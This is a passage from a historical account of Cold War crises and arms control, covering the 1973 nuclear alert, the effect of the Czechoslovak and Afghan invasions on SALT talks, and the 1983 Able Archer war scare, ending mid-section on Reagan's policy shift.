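| 25 October, 5:40 a.m. | 12:40 p.m. | A reply in Nixon's name reaches the Soviet embassy |
| 5:45 a.m. | 12:45 p.m. | The Politburo meets |
| Early afternoon | Evening | The Security Council creates a UN force |

Brezhnev proposed in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973) that the two countries urgently send troops to Egypt together. If Washington would not, Moscow would have "urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally". He presented joint action as something the two governments had already agreed to. Kissinger took offence even at the opening, "Mr. President", although he had begun his own message to Brezhnev the day before just as curtly.

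Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he had asked Kissinger and his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, to plan a firm response, including "even the shock of a military alert". The Nixon Foundation (2014) also says he received the letter that night. But Burr finds that Nixon did not see it until the next day and took no part in the discussions. Nixon was absorbed in Watergate, the scandal over a break-in at the Democratic Party's offices and the attempted cover-up, and Congress had just begun impeachment proceedings. Vice President Spiro Agnew had resigned two weeks earlier over a separate scandal. At 10:20 p.m. Kissinger told Haig that the Soviets would not "have taken on a functioning President".

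The officials who met that night belonged to the Washington Special Actions Group, the government's crisis committee. It met almost every day during the war, according to Quandt (2023), who then ran the Middle East office of the National Security Council. Its members feared that Soviet troops were about to leave for Egypt, partly because the Soviet airlift had stopped, which could mean that Moscow wanted the aircraft to carry soldiers. But the airlift may have stopped because of the ceasefire. According to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), Kissinger had told colleagues at lunch that day that Washington had promised to stop its deliveries if there was a ceasefire. He added "and they did", which seems to mean that the Soviets had stopped theirs. However, he had also come back from Moscow with the impression that they were "considering doing something".

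DEFCON is a five-step scale of readiness on which 1 means war. DEFCON 3 put nuclear-armed units on their highest peacetime alert, while DEFCON 2 would have made them ready for imminent use. Later that night the committee learned that some East German units were on alert and that transport planes in Budapest were preparing to fly to Egypt. The committee alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and ordered aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean.

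Some reports give a different trigger for the alert, a Soviet ship that American intelligence suspected of carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. The JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported on declassified CIA briefings about the ship. The suspicion may have added to the alarm, but Burr attributes the decision mainly to Brezhnev's letter and the stopped airlift.

The message to Sadat asked him, in effect, to withdraw his request for Soviet troops. The State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* cites Kissinger's explanation that withdrawing it would leave Moscow without an invitation. In the reply to Brezhnev, Kissinger and his colleagues rejected a joint force and warned of "incalculable consequences" if the Soviet Union acted alone. They argued that acting alone would break the Basic Principles and Article II of the 1973 agreement, but did not quote the passage on unilateral advantage.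 In place of a joint force, they offered to add American and Soviet non-combat personnel to the UN's ceasefire observers.

### Moscow's reply

Kissinger had expected to keep the alert secret from the public. American radio reported it within hours, and Dobrynin heard the news before Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft, telephoned him. Dobrynin then angrily called Kissinger to ask why Washington was creating the impression of a dangerous crisis. Kissinger told him that the alert would end the next day and that domestic considerations had been decisive, a claim Burr calls misleading.

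In Dobrynin's *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (1973), the ambassador told Moscow that the White House wanted to distract attention from Watergate and from Israel's conduct, and would later claim that its firmness had stopped the Soviet Union. He suggested accepting the offer of observers. He also wanted the Soviet government to accuse Washington of whipping up a "nuclear psychosis" and to publicly demand an explanation under Article IV.

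The Wilson Center's *Leonid Brezhnev's Daily Schedule, 20-29 October 1973* (1973) shows that on 25 October Brezhnev led a three-hour Politburo meeting, attended a congress of "peace-loving forces", and then led another Politburo meeting for an hour and a half. His reply to Washington, recorded in Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (1973), did not mention the alert. He wrote that he had already sent 70 observers to Cairo at Sadat's request, and agreed that they should work with an American group. Kissinger was plainly pleased, and admitted to Dobrynin that he had not been completely sure Brezhnev would react this way.

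That afternoon the Security Council called for a complete ceasefire and set up a UN force to supervise it. The Council's permanent members could not contribute troops, which kept both superpowers' soldiers out of Egypt. The Third Army was still trapped, and Brezhnev used the hotline again on the evening of 26 October. Kissinger pressed Israel to let food and other non-military supplies through, and Egyptian and Israeli officers began talks on 28 October. American pressure on Israel, which Brezhnev had been demanding since the 23rd, therefore did much to end the crisis.

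### Whether the alert deterred anything

The case that the alert worked depends mainly on the order of events. One night Brezhnev raised the possibility of sending troops, and the next day he sent 70 observers. Kissinger told a Chinese diplomat on 25 October that the threat had been a bluff, but years later he said that he had not seen it as one, and that the United States could not have run the risk in either case.

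Victor Israelyan, a former Soviet official, said that nobody in the Politburo planned any military move for the alert to deter, Burr reports. In his account, Brezhnev himself added the sentence about acting alone, hoping to frighten Washington into restraining Israel. The Soviet leaders did not expect a military reaction. Quandt also thought at the time that Brezhnev was bluffing, and later said of the alert that "we wanted to teach him a lesson".

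Brezhnev did consider other measures, which would have been dangerous but did not involve landing Soviet troops. According to Daily Alert's summary of an article by the historian Sergey Radchenko, Brezhnev asked the Politburo to think about stationing a naval force off Tel Aviv or allowing Egypt to strike deep into Israel. Radchenko, as quoted by Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon*, concludes that the affair was "simply a case of bad crisis management".

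Soviet records support him. On 21 October Brezhnev had started a call to his ambassador in Cairo at four in the morning. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, wrote to him on 29 October that he was overstraining himself. *Personal Letter from the Head of the KGB, Yurii Andropov* (1973) describes Washington promising every morning that a ceasefire was close, and Sadat announcing a catastrophe every afternoon. Andropov suspected a deliberate attempt to exhaust the Soviet leadership. He did not mention the nuclear alert, which is hard to explain if it had changed Soviet policy four days earlier.

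The alert probably did not prevent a Soviet landing, since no known record shows that Brezhnev had decided on one. It may have discouraged the lesser measures, but there is no direct evidence of that. Israelyan's account is a recollection, and the American offer of observers gave Brezhnev a way to back down that he might have taken even without the alert. The alert also risked leading Moscow to raise the readiness of its own nuclear forces. That did not happen because the Politburo showed restraint, which the Americans could not count on.

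### Why no crisis agreement followed

After the Cuban crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline because the leaders' letters had taken hours to get through. They did not have this problem in October 1973. Brezhnev and the White House exchanged messages several times a day, and the longest delay on the night of the alert was the time the Americans took to write their reply.

They also already had an agreement for this purpose, and it had made little difference, so another promise to consult would not have constrained them any more. Washington invoked Article II against Moscow, and Dobrynin wanted to invoke Article IV against Washington, but neither government treated the 1973 agreement as a reason to consult before it acted. Kissinger did not tell the Soviets that he was alerting nuclear forces, and Brezhnev had threatened to act alone in the same letter that praised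 joint action.

A more useful agreement would have dealt with the Middle East itself, and Nixon had wanted one. On 20 October he instructed Kissinger to work out a settlement with Brezhnev that the superpowers would press their clients to accept. Kissinger ignored him. Kissinger wanted the Arabs to depend on Washington for any peace, which meant keeping Moscow out, and he had told Meir that American strategy was to "keep the Arabs down and the Russians down". Brezhnev had asked for joint action in his letter, and Washington had refused.

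Leaders also seem to have been less afraid than in 1962, at least in Moscow. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, thought the alert was staged for political effect. Nixon later called Brezhnev's letter perhaps the most serious threat to U.S.-Soviet relations since the Cuban missile crisis, but he had been absent during the crucial hours.

### The alert, Watergate and the trade law

The alert caused an immediate quarrel between the United States and its NATO allies, who complained that they had received no advance notice. Kissinger told the French ambassador that the Europeans had behaved as "hostile powers". There is little sign, however, that the alert damaged arms control. The SALT negotiations were already going slowly in June 1973. Before the alert, during the visit that produced the ceasefire, Gromyko told Kissinger that Moscow was "rethinking SALT".

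Watergate did more lasting harm, because it left Soviet leaders unsure what Nixon could deliver. In October 1973 Andropov thought that impeachment had become a realistic threat and that pro-Israel members of Congress were limiting Nixon's ability to carry out what he had agreed with Brezhnev that summer. Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974, five weeks after his last summit in Moscow.

The dispute over trade had begun a year before the alert. In October 1972 Senator Jackson, thinking mainly of Soviet Jews, proposed denying normal tariff rates and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. His proposal, the Jackson-Vanik amendment, became law on 3 January 1975, and would have done so without any crisis in the Middle East. Moscow cancelled its 1972 trade agreement with Washington that month. In the Basic Principles the two governments had called commercial ties a "necessary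 element" of better relations, so the Soviet Union could reasonably regard the law as a broken promise.

### The agreements of 1974

In a June 1973 statement published in the United Nations treaty series, Nixon and Brezhnev had pledged to try to sign a permanent agreement on offensive weapons in 1974. They failed, but still met in Moscow from 27 June to 3 July 1974 (United Nations, *Joint US-Soviet Communique*, 1974). On the last day they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

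Tests near the 150-kiloton limit are easy to detect, so the limit avoided the earlier problem of telling small explosions from earthquakes. The two sides still had to measure the size of each explosion, and they planned to exchange geological data about their test sites to help with that. They set the limit to begin only on 31 March 1976, which gave both almost 21 months to test larger weapons first.

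In November 1974 Brezhnev met Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, near Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast. They agreed that each side could have 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, and that up to 1,320 of the missiles could carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. Unlike the SALT I limits, these were equal and included bombers, and they became the basis of SALT II. But they were so high that the United States could keep adding warheads to its missiles, and the Soviet Union could do the same with the multiple-warhead missiles it was just beginning to deploy.

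The two leaders reached this agreement thirteen months after the alert, which had neither started nor stopped the negotiations. The talks had begun in 1972 and had a deadline because the SALT I freeze would expire in 1977.

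## Why talks stopped after Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan

Two Soviet invasions did more harm to arms control than the alert of October 1973, although neither brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. The invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the start of the missile talks by about a year, and the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 interrupted talks for several years.

### The announcement planned for 21 August 1968

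President Johnson had wanted missile talks since January 1967, but Soviet leaders put him off. When he met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, Kosygin doubted that they could achieve much while Vietnam and the Middle East were in turmoil. According to the Office of the Historian, the Soviet government delayed the talks by tying them to settlements there. Making progress on one subject depend on the other side's conduct in another is called linkage. The term later became associated with Nixon and Kissinger, but the Soviet government was already using the tactic.

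In June 1968, Kosygin agreed to talks. On 19 August the Soviet leaders invited Johnson to Leningrad for early October, and Kosygin then proposed that negotiators meet in Geneva on 30 September. The White House planned to announce the summit at 10 a.m. on 21 August.

Johnson wrote in his memoirs, quoted in CAFE's *A Shattering Moment*, that he understood drastic Soviet action in Czechoslovakia would derail the talks. The Soviet government had been pressing Alexander Dubček, the country's communist leader, to reverse his reforms. In late July Clark Clifford, the defence secretary, warned that Soviet troops might intervene and advised Johnson not to rush into a meeting. In early August the danger seemed to ease after Dubček reached an understanding with the Soviet leaders.

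On the evening of 20 August Dobrynin came to the White House and read out a message saying that Soviet troops were entering Czechoslovakia and falsely claiming that its government had requested them. The message added that the events "should not harm the Soviet-American relations". The record of the meeting, published with the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Czechoslovakia to the Department of State* (1968), shows Johnson promising to study the message and then asking whether Moscow had approved the summit announcement. He does not seem to have realized yet that the summit could not go ahead. *The Washington Post* reported that while Dobrynin was delivering the news, Rusk was telling a Democratic Party committee that he expected early missile talks.

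Johnson called his advisers together at 10:15 p.m. Rusk thought the timing showed that the Soviets "hold the USA in contempt". General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the United States did not have the forces to respond. Johnson asked whether going to the summit would look like condoning the invasion, and his advisers agreed to hold back the announcement.

### Johnson's attempts to revive the talks

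Johnson still pursued the talks, and on 27 August, a week after the invasion, he approved a negotiating position. In September Walt Rostow, his national security adviser, gave Dobrynin four general principles for limiting missiles, and the Soviets accepted them after adding one word. They also proposed others, including "equal security" for both sides.

Most of the resistance came from Washington. Charles Bohlen, a senior diplomat and Soviet specialist, warned that a summit would seem to condone the invasion and would undercut efforts to strengthen NATO. The Joint Chiefs opposed even consulting the allies about talks. On 17 October Adrian Fisher of the disarmament agency ACDA urged Rusk to recommend starting talks at once, because the next administration would need months to prepare. Rusk declined to pass this on to Johnson, according to the agency's official history.

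Nixon won the election on 5 November. Rostow reported that Moscow was still "clearly ready to go", and the White House suggested a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 December. But Nixon let Moscow know he objected, and Kissinger told a Soviet official that a summit before the inauguration would only be propaganda to embarrass the new president. The Soviets preferred to wait for Nixon. Clifford had warned that his team might need a year to get ready, and the talks opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, almost exactly a year later.

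*Lyndon B. Johnson's 1968 Failed Visit to the USSR*, a Russian study by Pupyshev, concludes that the summit could well have taken place without the Czechoslovak reforms and the American election. That is persuasive, because both leaders still wanted to meet after the invasion. The invasion also delayed the NPT, which the Senate approved only in March 1969, more than eight months after it was signed.

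### What the delay cost

On 16 August 1968, four days before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the US Air Force launched its first Minuteman III from Cape Kennedy, Florida. The missile flew about 5,000 miles to a target near Ascension Island in the Atlantic, according to Hill Air Force Base's *Aug. 16 marks 50th anniversary of first Minuteman III launch* (2018). It could carry three separately aimed warheads (MIRVs). The United States deployed it in 1970, before the two sides had agreed on any limit, and the Soviet Union deployed its first equivalent in 1975.

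MIRVs made striking first more attractive. When each missile carried one warhead, an attacker used up at least one missile for every enemy missile it destroyed. With three accurate warheads on each missile, an attacker could destroy several enemy missiles for every one it fired, and might hope to win an exchange by going first.

The delay mattered because a ban on MIRVs would have been easiest to verify before testing was complete. Michael Krepon argued on Arms Control Wonk (2016) that outside instruments could have monitored a ban on flight tests without on-site inspections. Once a country had tested and deployed MIRVs, inspectors might have to look inside a missile's nose cone to count its warheads. Potter (1977) called it a myth that the chance of an effective ban had passed by 1970. Even if he was right, a later ban would have been harder to negotiate.

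Starting the talks earlier would probably not have produced a ban on MIRVs. Johnson's negotiating position left them out, and his officials had decided on 7 August to go ahead with the flight tests as scheduled. Nixon's negotiators later proposed to ban deployment but let the United States keep making and storing the MIRVs it had tested. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment, which nobody could check, and to allow the tests they still needed. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote in a memoir quoted in Krepon's *Why MIRV?* that cynics might suspect the two sides of cooperating to keep the weapon.

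The United States came to regret its handling of MIRVs. Kienenger's *Diverting the Arms Race* argues that Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how fast the Soviet Union could develop them and gave it a chance to overtake the United States. *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Soviets had far more by the early 1980s.

The delay may have had a greater effect on the number of missile launchers. Johnson's position of August 1968 resembled the eventual SALT I agreements. It called for a freeze on launchers, equal limits on missile defences and verification mainly by national technical means. The Soviet Union added about 500 ICBMs while the talks went on, so an earlier freeze could have stopped the build-up sooner. But the Soviets had insisted on equal security and might well have refused a freeze, as they had in 1964.

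### SALT II and its opponents

When Carter became president in 1977 he tried to replace the limits that Ford and Brezhnev had agreed at Vladivostok with lower ones. Brezhnev refused to discard them, and the negotiations took two more years. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Its main terms were:

| Subject | SALT II limit |
|---|---|
| Long-range missile launchers and bombers | 2,400 for each side at first, then 2,250 from January 1981 |
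| New land-based launchers | No construction |
| New types of long-range weapon | Restricted |
| Verification | National technical means |
| Duration | Until the end of 1985 |

The treaty would have required the Soviet Union to give up about 270 launchers and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*. The United States was below the ceiling and could have added more. American critics objected to what the treaty left out. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more weight, so each could eventually hold more warheads. The treaty also did not count the Soviet Backfire, a medium-range bomber that might reach the United States. Two months before Carter signed, a group of retired officers called the treaty an "act of phased surrender", according to The National Interest's *The Other Cuba Crisis That Rocked Russia and America*.

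Soviet conduct elsewhere gave the critics more arguments. In 1975 Cuban troops with Soviet weapons helped one side win power in Angola. In 1977 and 1978 the Soviet Union flew arms and Cuban soldiers to Ethiopia for its war with Somalia over the Ogaden desert. Neither action broke an arms control agreement, but many Americans saw them as attempts to gain the "unilateral advantage" that the two governments had renounced in 1972. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later wrote that SALT lay buried in the sands of the Ogaden.

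A few weeks after Carter sent SALT II to the Senate, news broke that a Soviet army brigade was stationed in Cuba. It had been there since the early 1960s and could not threaten the United States. *The National Interest* argues that the discovery would not have caused such an uproar a year or two earlier, before public opinion hardened and a presidential campaign approached. The dispute delayed Senate action on the treaty until late 1979.

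On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 new American missiles in Western Europe from 1983, while offering to negotiate about them. The decision probably did not lose SALT II any votes in the Senate, where many critics wanted a stronger defence, but it weakened Moscow's interest in the treaty, because SALT II would not have prevented the deployment. Soviet leaders decided to invade Afghanistan at about the same time. If they already expected the Senate to reject SALT II, they had less to lose by invading.

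### Whether the invasion killed SALT II

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in late December 1979. Commandos stormed the palace of Hafizullah Amin, the communist leader, and killed him, and the KGB installed Babrak Karmal in his place, according to the chapter *Détente's Decline and Soviet Overreach, 1973–1979*. On 3 January 1980, Carter asked Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, to delay the floor debate on the SALT II treaty. The White House (1980) said Carter still believed the treaty served American security, but the invasion had made considering it "inappropriate at this time".

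Some people thought the SALT II treaty was already lost. General Edward Rowny, who had represented the Joint Chiefs in the negotiations and opposed the treaty, estimated that it had about 55 votes, twelve short of the 67 it needed. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny*, he said it had been "dead in the water" for months. He had reason to play down its chances, but the Senate Armed Services Committee had also written a critical report, and Byrd's constituents were writing to him to oppose the treaty. A January 1980 press report in the CIA's files shows that even people who followed the treaty closely disagreed about whether it was nearly dead before the invasion.

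Carter was still bargaining for votes days before the invasion. On 17 December he replied to nineteen senators who had written to him with concerns, and in his *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979) he welcomed their praise for his plans to spend more on defence. *Delay on SALT* (Southerland, 1980) reported that the White House hoped to begin the floor debate early in 1980 and hold a vote in the spring. Kennedy had won over doubters in 1963 with similar promises, although he had far fewer votes to find.

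The treaty was already short of votes when the invasion ended the bargaining over it. Without the invasion, Carter might have won enough senators with higher defence spending, but he would have needed nearly all of those still undecided, and defeat seems more likely. Although it supported the treaty, The Christian Science Monitor's *SALT important even after Afghanistan* called the delay a "realistic appraisal" of its chances. Carter's officials spent much of 1980 discussing whether and how to revive the treaty, but never did.

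### Why one interruption lasted longer

| | Czechoslovakia | Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| What the invasion stopped | A summit and the start of talks | A Senate vote on a signed treaty |
| Next president's view | Wanted talks on his own terms | Opposed the treaty |
| Talks on long-range weapons resumed | November 1969 | June 1982 |
| Next signed limit on nuclear weapons | SALT I, May 1972 | INF Treaty, December 1987 |

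Nixon could start talks without Senate approval, but Carter needed 67 senators to revive SALT II. This difference probably mattered more than how angry Americans were at the Soviet Union. It also meant Carter could not simply wait for the anger to fade, since many senators had opposed the treaty before the invasion of Afghanistan.

Elections delayed progress in both cases, but with different results. Nixon stopped Johnson's summit because he wanted to do the negotiating himself. Ronald Reagan, who defeated Carter in November 1980, had campaigned against SALT II and wanted to build up American forces before bargaining. His talks with the Soviets on long-range weapons began in 1982 and ended when the Soviets walked out late in 1983.

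The Czechoslovak army did not resist, and by 1969 the Soviet occupation was firmly established and Washington could ignore it. But the Afghans fought back for nine years with American weapons, so the war kept reminding American voters of the invasion.

Linking arms talks to Soviet conduct did not get the Soviet Union to leave Czechoslovakia or Afghanistan. Rostow had warned in 1968 that Moscow ought to set a date for withdrawing its troops from Czechoslovakia before a summit. Moscow set no date, and Nixon opened talks anyway. He had hoped to trade the talks for Soviet help on Vietnam and the Middle East, but Kissinger remembered his first years with Dobrynin as a time of "seemingly endless crises". Carter's delay of SALT II did not get Soviet troops out of Afghanistan either.

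Supporters of arms control could argue that limits on Soviet missiles were most valuable when the Soviet Union was behaving aggressively. Carter came close to saying so in his statement of January 1980, since he still thought the SALT II treaty was good for American security. But he needed the Senate's approval, and senators would not vote to trust a government that had just invaded its neighbour. American politics therefore tied arms control to Soviet conduct as much as presidential strategy did. The Soviet government had faced a similar difficulty in 1965, when American aircraft were bombing its ally North Vietnam.

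Some kinds of agreement lasted. Nye (1982), in *The U.S. and Soviet Stakes in Nuclear Nonproliferation*, asked whether cooperation against the spread of nuclear weapons could survive the new tension, and noted that it was the oldest area of US-Soviet arms control. Both governments remained in the NPT, which served their interests even when relations were bad.

### Keeping to a treaty that was never in force

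Neither country ratified SALT II, but both largely kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022). International law gave them one reason to do so, because a state that has signed a treaty should not act to defeat its purpose while ratification is pending, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* explains. Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed, yet in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint.

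Self-interest was probably the stronger reason. The treaty capped the number of warheads on each existing type of missile, which kept the Soviet Union from adding more warheads to its large missiles, the use of them that most worried the United States. It also limited how many American bombers could carry long-range cruise missiles, a limit Moscow wanted. Staying within the limits was easy at first. The United States was below the overall ceiling, and the Soviet Union was never bound to make its 270 reductions because the treaty never took effect.

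Staying within the SALT II limits became harder as new American weapons entered service. In 1985 Reagan agreed to dismantle an older missile submarine so that a new one would not break the limits. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer be bound by them, citing Soviet violations. That November the Air Force exceeded the limits by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles, eleven months after the treaty would have expired if ratified.

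## The 1983 war scare and Reagan's turn to negotiation

Reagan signed no agreement limiting nuclear weapons in his first three years as president, and by late 1983 relations with Moscow were close to their lowest point since the Second World War. That November NATO held an exercise that some historians compare with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, while others think it alarmed almost nobody. The comparison depends on whether Soviet leaders really feared an attack and whether fear of war made Reagan readier to negotiate.

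### The events of the year

Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack. The senior Soviet commanders had lived through the German surprise attack of 1941. Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB before he succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, had started a programme called RYaN, from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign posts a list of things to watch for. Over the next few years the planners considered signs such as unusually full car parks in Washington, large blood drives, museum closures and the mass slaughter of livestock.

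On 8 March Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and on 23 March he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a missile shield. He guessed in his diary that the work might take twenty years or more. Soviet planners feared that two accurate new American missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident D-5, could destroy most Soviet missiles in a first strike and that the shield would stop the rest, leaving the Soviet Union unable to retaliate.

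On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Airlines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from New York to Seoul with 269 people on board. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, privately told the East German security chief that Moscow had been sure the airliner was a spy plane. The Politburo held an emergency meeting on 2 September.

On 26 September the Soviet satellite warning system reported a mass launch of American missiles, which would have given Moscow at most 25 minutes to respond. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided the alarm was false, and the General Staff accepted his judgement at once.

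NATO's autumn exercises began with an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in 170 flights under radio silence. They ended in early November with Able Archer 83, in which headquarters staff practised sending the messages that would release nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons. NATO replied with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities and, when these failed, with an all-out attack.

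NATO held a version of the Able Archer exercise every year, but in 1983 it used new message formats and simulated each step from normal readiness to general alert. Some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads. American officials knew that Moscow was nervous, and the National Security Council kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal.

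Later that month the West German parliament voted to accept its share of the 572 American missiles that NATO had agreed in 1979 to deploy. When the first missiles arrived, the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks on medium-range weapons, and the talks on long-range weapons stopped soon afterwards. The walkout was also a political defeat for Moscow, which had assured its allies that it would prevent the deployment.

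### The case that the danger was real

The story that Able Archer nearly led to war began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow had sent an urgent telegram reporting an alert at American bases, and that the KGB feared a countdown to nuclear war had begun. But in May 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and attributed the talk of war to propaganda.

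General Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Force in Europe during the exercise, disagreed, and said so in a memorandum when he retired in January 1989. The memorandum prompted a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the board's report, concluded that Washington might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

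The government kept the review secret until October 2015. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published it with a commentary in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* and called it the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real.

The board relied mainly on evidence of Soviet military activity. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier exercises. Almost all other flying stopped from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would fire them.

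According to Perroots's memorandum, which the State Department later published, the fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany received orders on the evening of 2 November to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied to all the divisions, at least 108 aircraft were involved. One squadron had trouble balancing its load, and Perroots's analysts concluded that it was carrying a combination of weapons it had never carried before.

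Perroots told his commander there was not enough evidence to raise the American alert level in response. He learned only in December that the Soviet 4th Air Army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", and he later wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known. The board praised his decision but thought he had acted on instinct, since nobody had warned officers in Europe that Soviet thinking might have changed.

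This evidence is good on what Soviet air forces did but much weaker on why they did it. The board admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. It also argued that the intelligence agencies should have weighed the consequences of being wrong. Even if propaganda was the most likely explanation in 1984, dismissing a real fear would have been far more dangerous than taking a false one seriously.

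### The case against

In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used East German and Czechoslovak archives, along with interviews and memoirs of Soviet officials. He found that Warsaw Pact intelligence knew the scenario of NATO's Able Archer exercise in advance. The East German military wrote in an overview that NATO was rehearsing nuclear war for the purposes of the exercise, and that this did not reflect its view of the world situation. A Czechoslovak report on the autumn exercises covered Able Archer in little more than a page. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war.

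Miles argues that RYaN could not have caused a panic because it hardly existed. In October 1983 Kryuchkov told the East Germans that the central decisions about it had yet to be made, and the KGB did not settle its final list of 292 indicators until 1986. The board described a computer model that used 40,000 factors and had calculated by 1984 that Soviet power had fallen to 45 per cent of American power. The KGB may have been running an unfinished version. If so, senior officials probably did not trust it. The East German spy chief Markus Wolf considered the whole programme a "burdensome waste of time".

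Two other historians had reached similar conclusions. In 2009 Vojtech Mastny questioned the story of a near miss. In a study whose German title translates as "The Non-Crisis", Mark Kramer examined the Politburo's meetings of 15 and 24 November and found no discussion of the exercise. At the second meeting the members decided not to shoot down a foreign aircraft if one strayed into Soviet airspace again. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram. Kramer suspects that KGB officers passed on rumours about the exercise, as their orders required, and that Gordievsky misread them.

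Miles also cites Andropov, who told the East German security chief in July 1981 that the Americans were "preparing for war" but not willing to start one. Andropov feared they wanted enough superiority to force Soviet concessions without fighting. In June 1983 he told Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the 1963 test ban, that war might come through miscalculation.

Some of the sceptics' arguments are weaker. Miles argues that frightened commanders would have prolonged the Soviet alert, yet it ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear use. But the board found that the halt in flying lasted until the 10th, so his argument depends on a single day. Miles also takes the quick dismissal of Petrov's alarm as proof that the General Staff did not expect an attack, but it may show only that officers distrusted a new warning system.

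Many of Miles's witnesses were generals and officials speaking years later who had reason to deny that they had panicked. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev called Gordievsky's claims "self-serving falsifications". The East Germans did not always know what the KGB knew. Andropov was gravely ill and working from bed, so the Politburo's records may not cover everything he heard, although his guards remembered no emergency visits during the exercise.

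Most of the evidence on both sides is compatible. Soviet air commanders could have armed their aircraft as a precaution without the Politburo discussing it, and Soviet officials have admitted that some military districts took "certain steps". The State Department's historians wrote that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently than in previous years, but that the reason remains unclear. No available evidence shows that Soviet leaders considered striking first. The greater danger was probably that American commanders would answer the Soviet alert with one of their own, which Soviet officers might have mistaken for the start of an attack.

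### Closed records and new releases

The KGB's archives have never been generally open to historians, and much other Soviet material is inaccessible. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee report on the exercise is still secret, though Gordon Barrass, a former member of the committee, has said that its conclusions were more reassuring than the American board's. Almost all the intercepted communications in the board's review remain blacked out, and these might show what Soviet units thought they were responding to. The dates of the exercise are also disputed. A British report of March 1984 gave 2 to 11 November, but a letter reprinted in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) rejects those dates, citing an American after-action report.

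The State Department published Perroots's memorandum in a volume of documents in February 2021, and newspapers announced that the world had come close to accidental nuclear war. In *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Miles (2021) replied that the rest of the volume did not support such dramatic claims. The volume disappeared from the department's website in 2022. It came back in January 2025 without its 15 pages on Able Archer, according to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*. The department attributed the removal to a 2024 appeals court ruling that allowed the CIA to withhold the original memorandum.

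The National Security Archive (2025) put the deleted pages back online that November, with other records. One of these records was a confidential Soviet military journal of February 1984, in which a colonel wrote that NATO's 1983 exercises were so realistic that it was "difficult to catch the difference" between training and preparation for an attack. His article is rare Soviet evidence from the time, but it makes a general complaint and does not show that anyone expected an attack in November 1983. A CIA study in the same release left open how far the war scare was real and how far parts of the Soviet government had used it for their own ends. The CIA's analysts thought that the new Pershing II missiles gave Moscow another reason to strike first if it believed NATO was about to use nuclear weapons.

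The latest history, Michael Dobbs's *The Six Minute War* (2026), recounts the events of 1983 in order and briefly dismisses the sceptics. In a review in *Unfriendly Exchange*, Lewis (2026) suspects that there was a war scare, but only on the Soviet side. The Americans thought the exercise had gone normally and began to worry only as intelligence about the Soviet reaction came in over the following months. The two governments therefore could not have drawn a shared lesson from the scare, as they had from the slow letters of October 1962, when leaders in both capitals sensed the danger.

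### What changed Reagan's mind

On 16 January 1984 Reagan gave a speech calling for dialogue with the Soviet Union, in a much friendlier tone than he had used in March 1983. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that this was a real change of policy and that the events of autumn 1983 had caused it by making him afraid of nuclear war. Others hold that he had always meant to rebuild American strength and then negotiate.

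The order of events narrows the possibilities.

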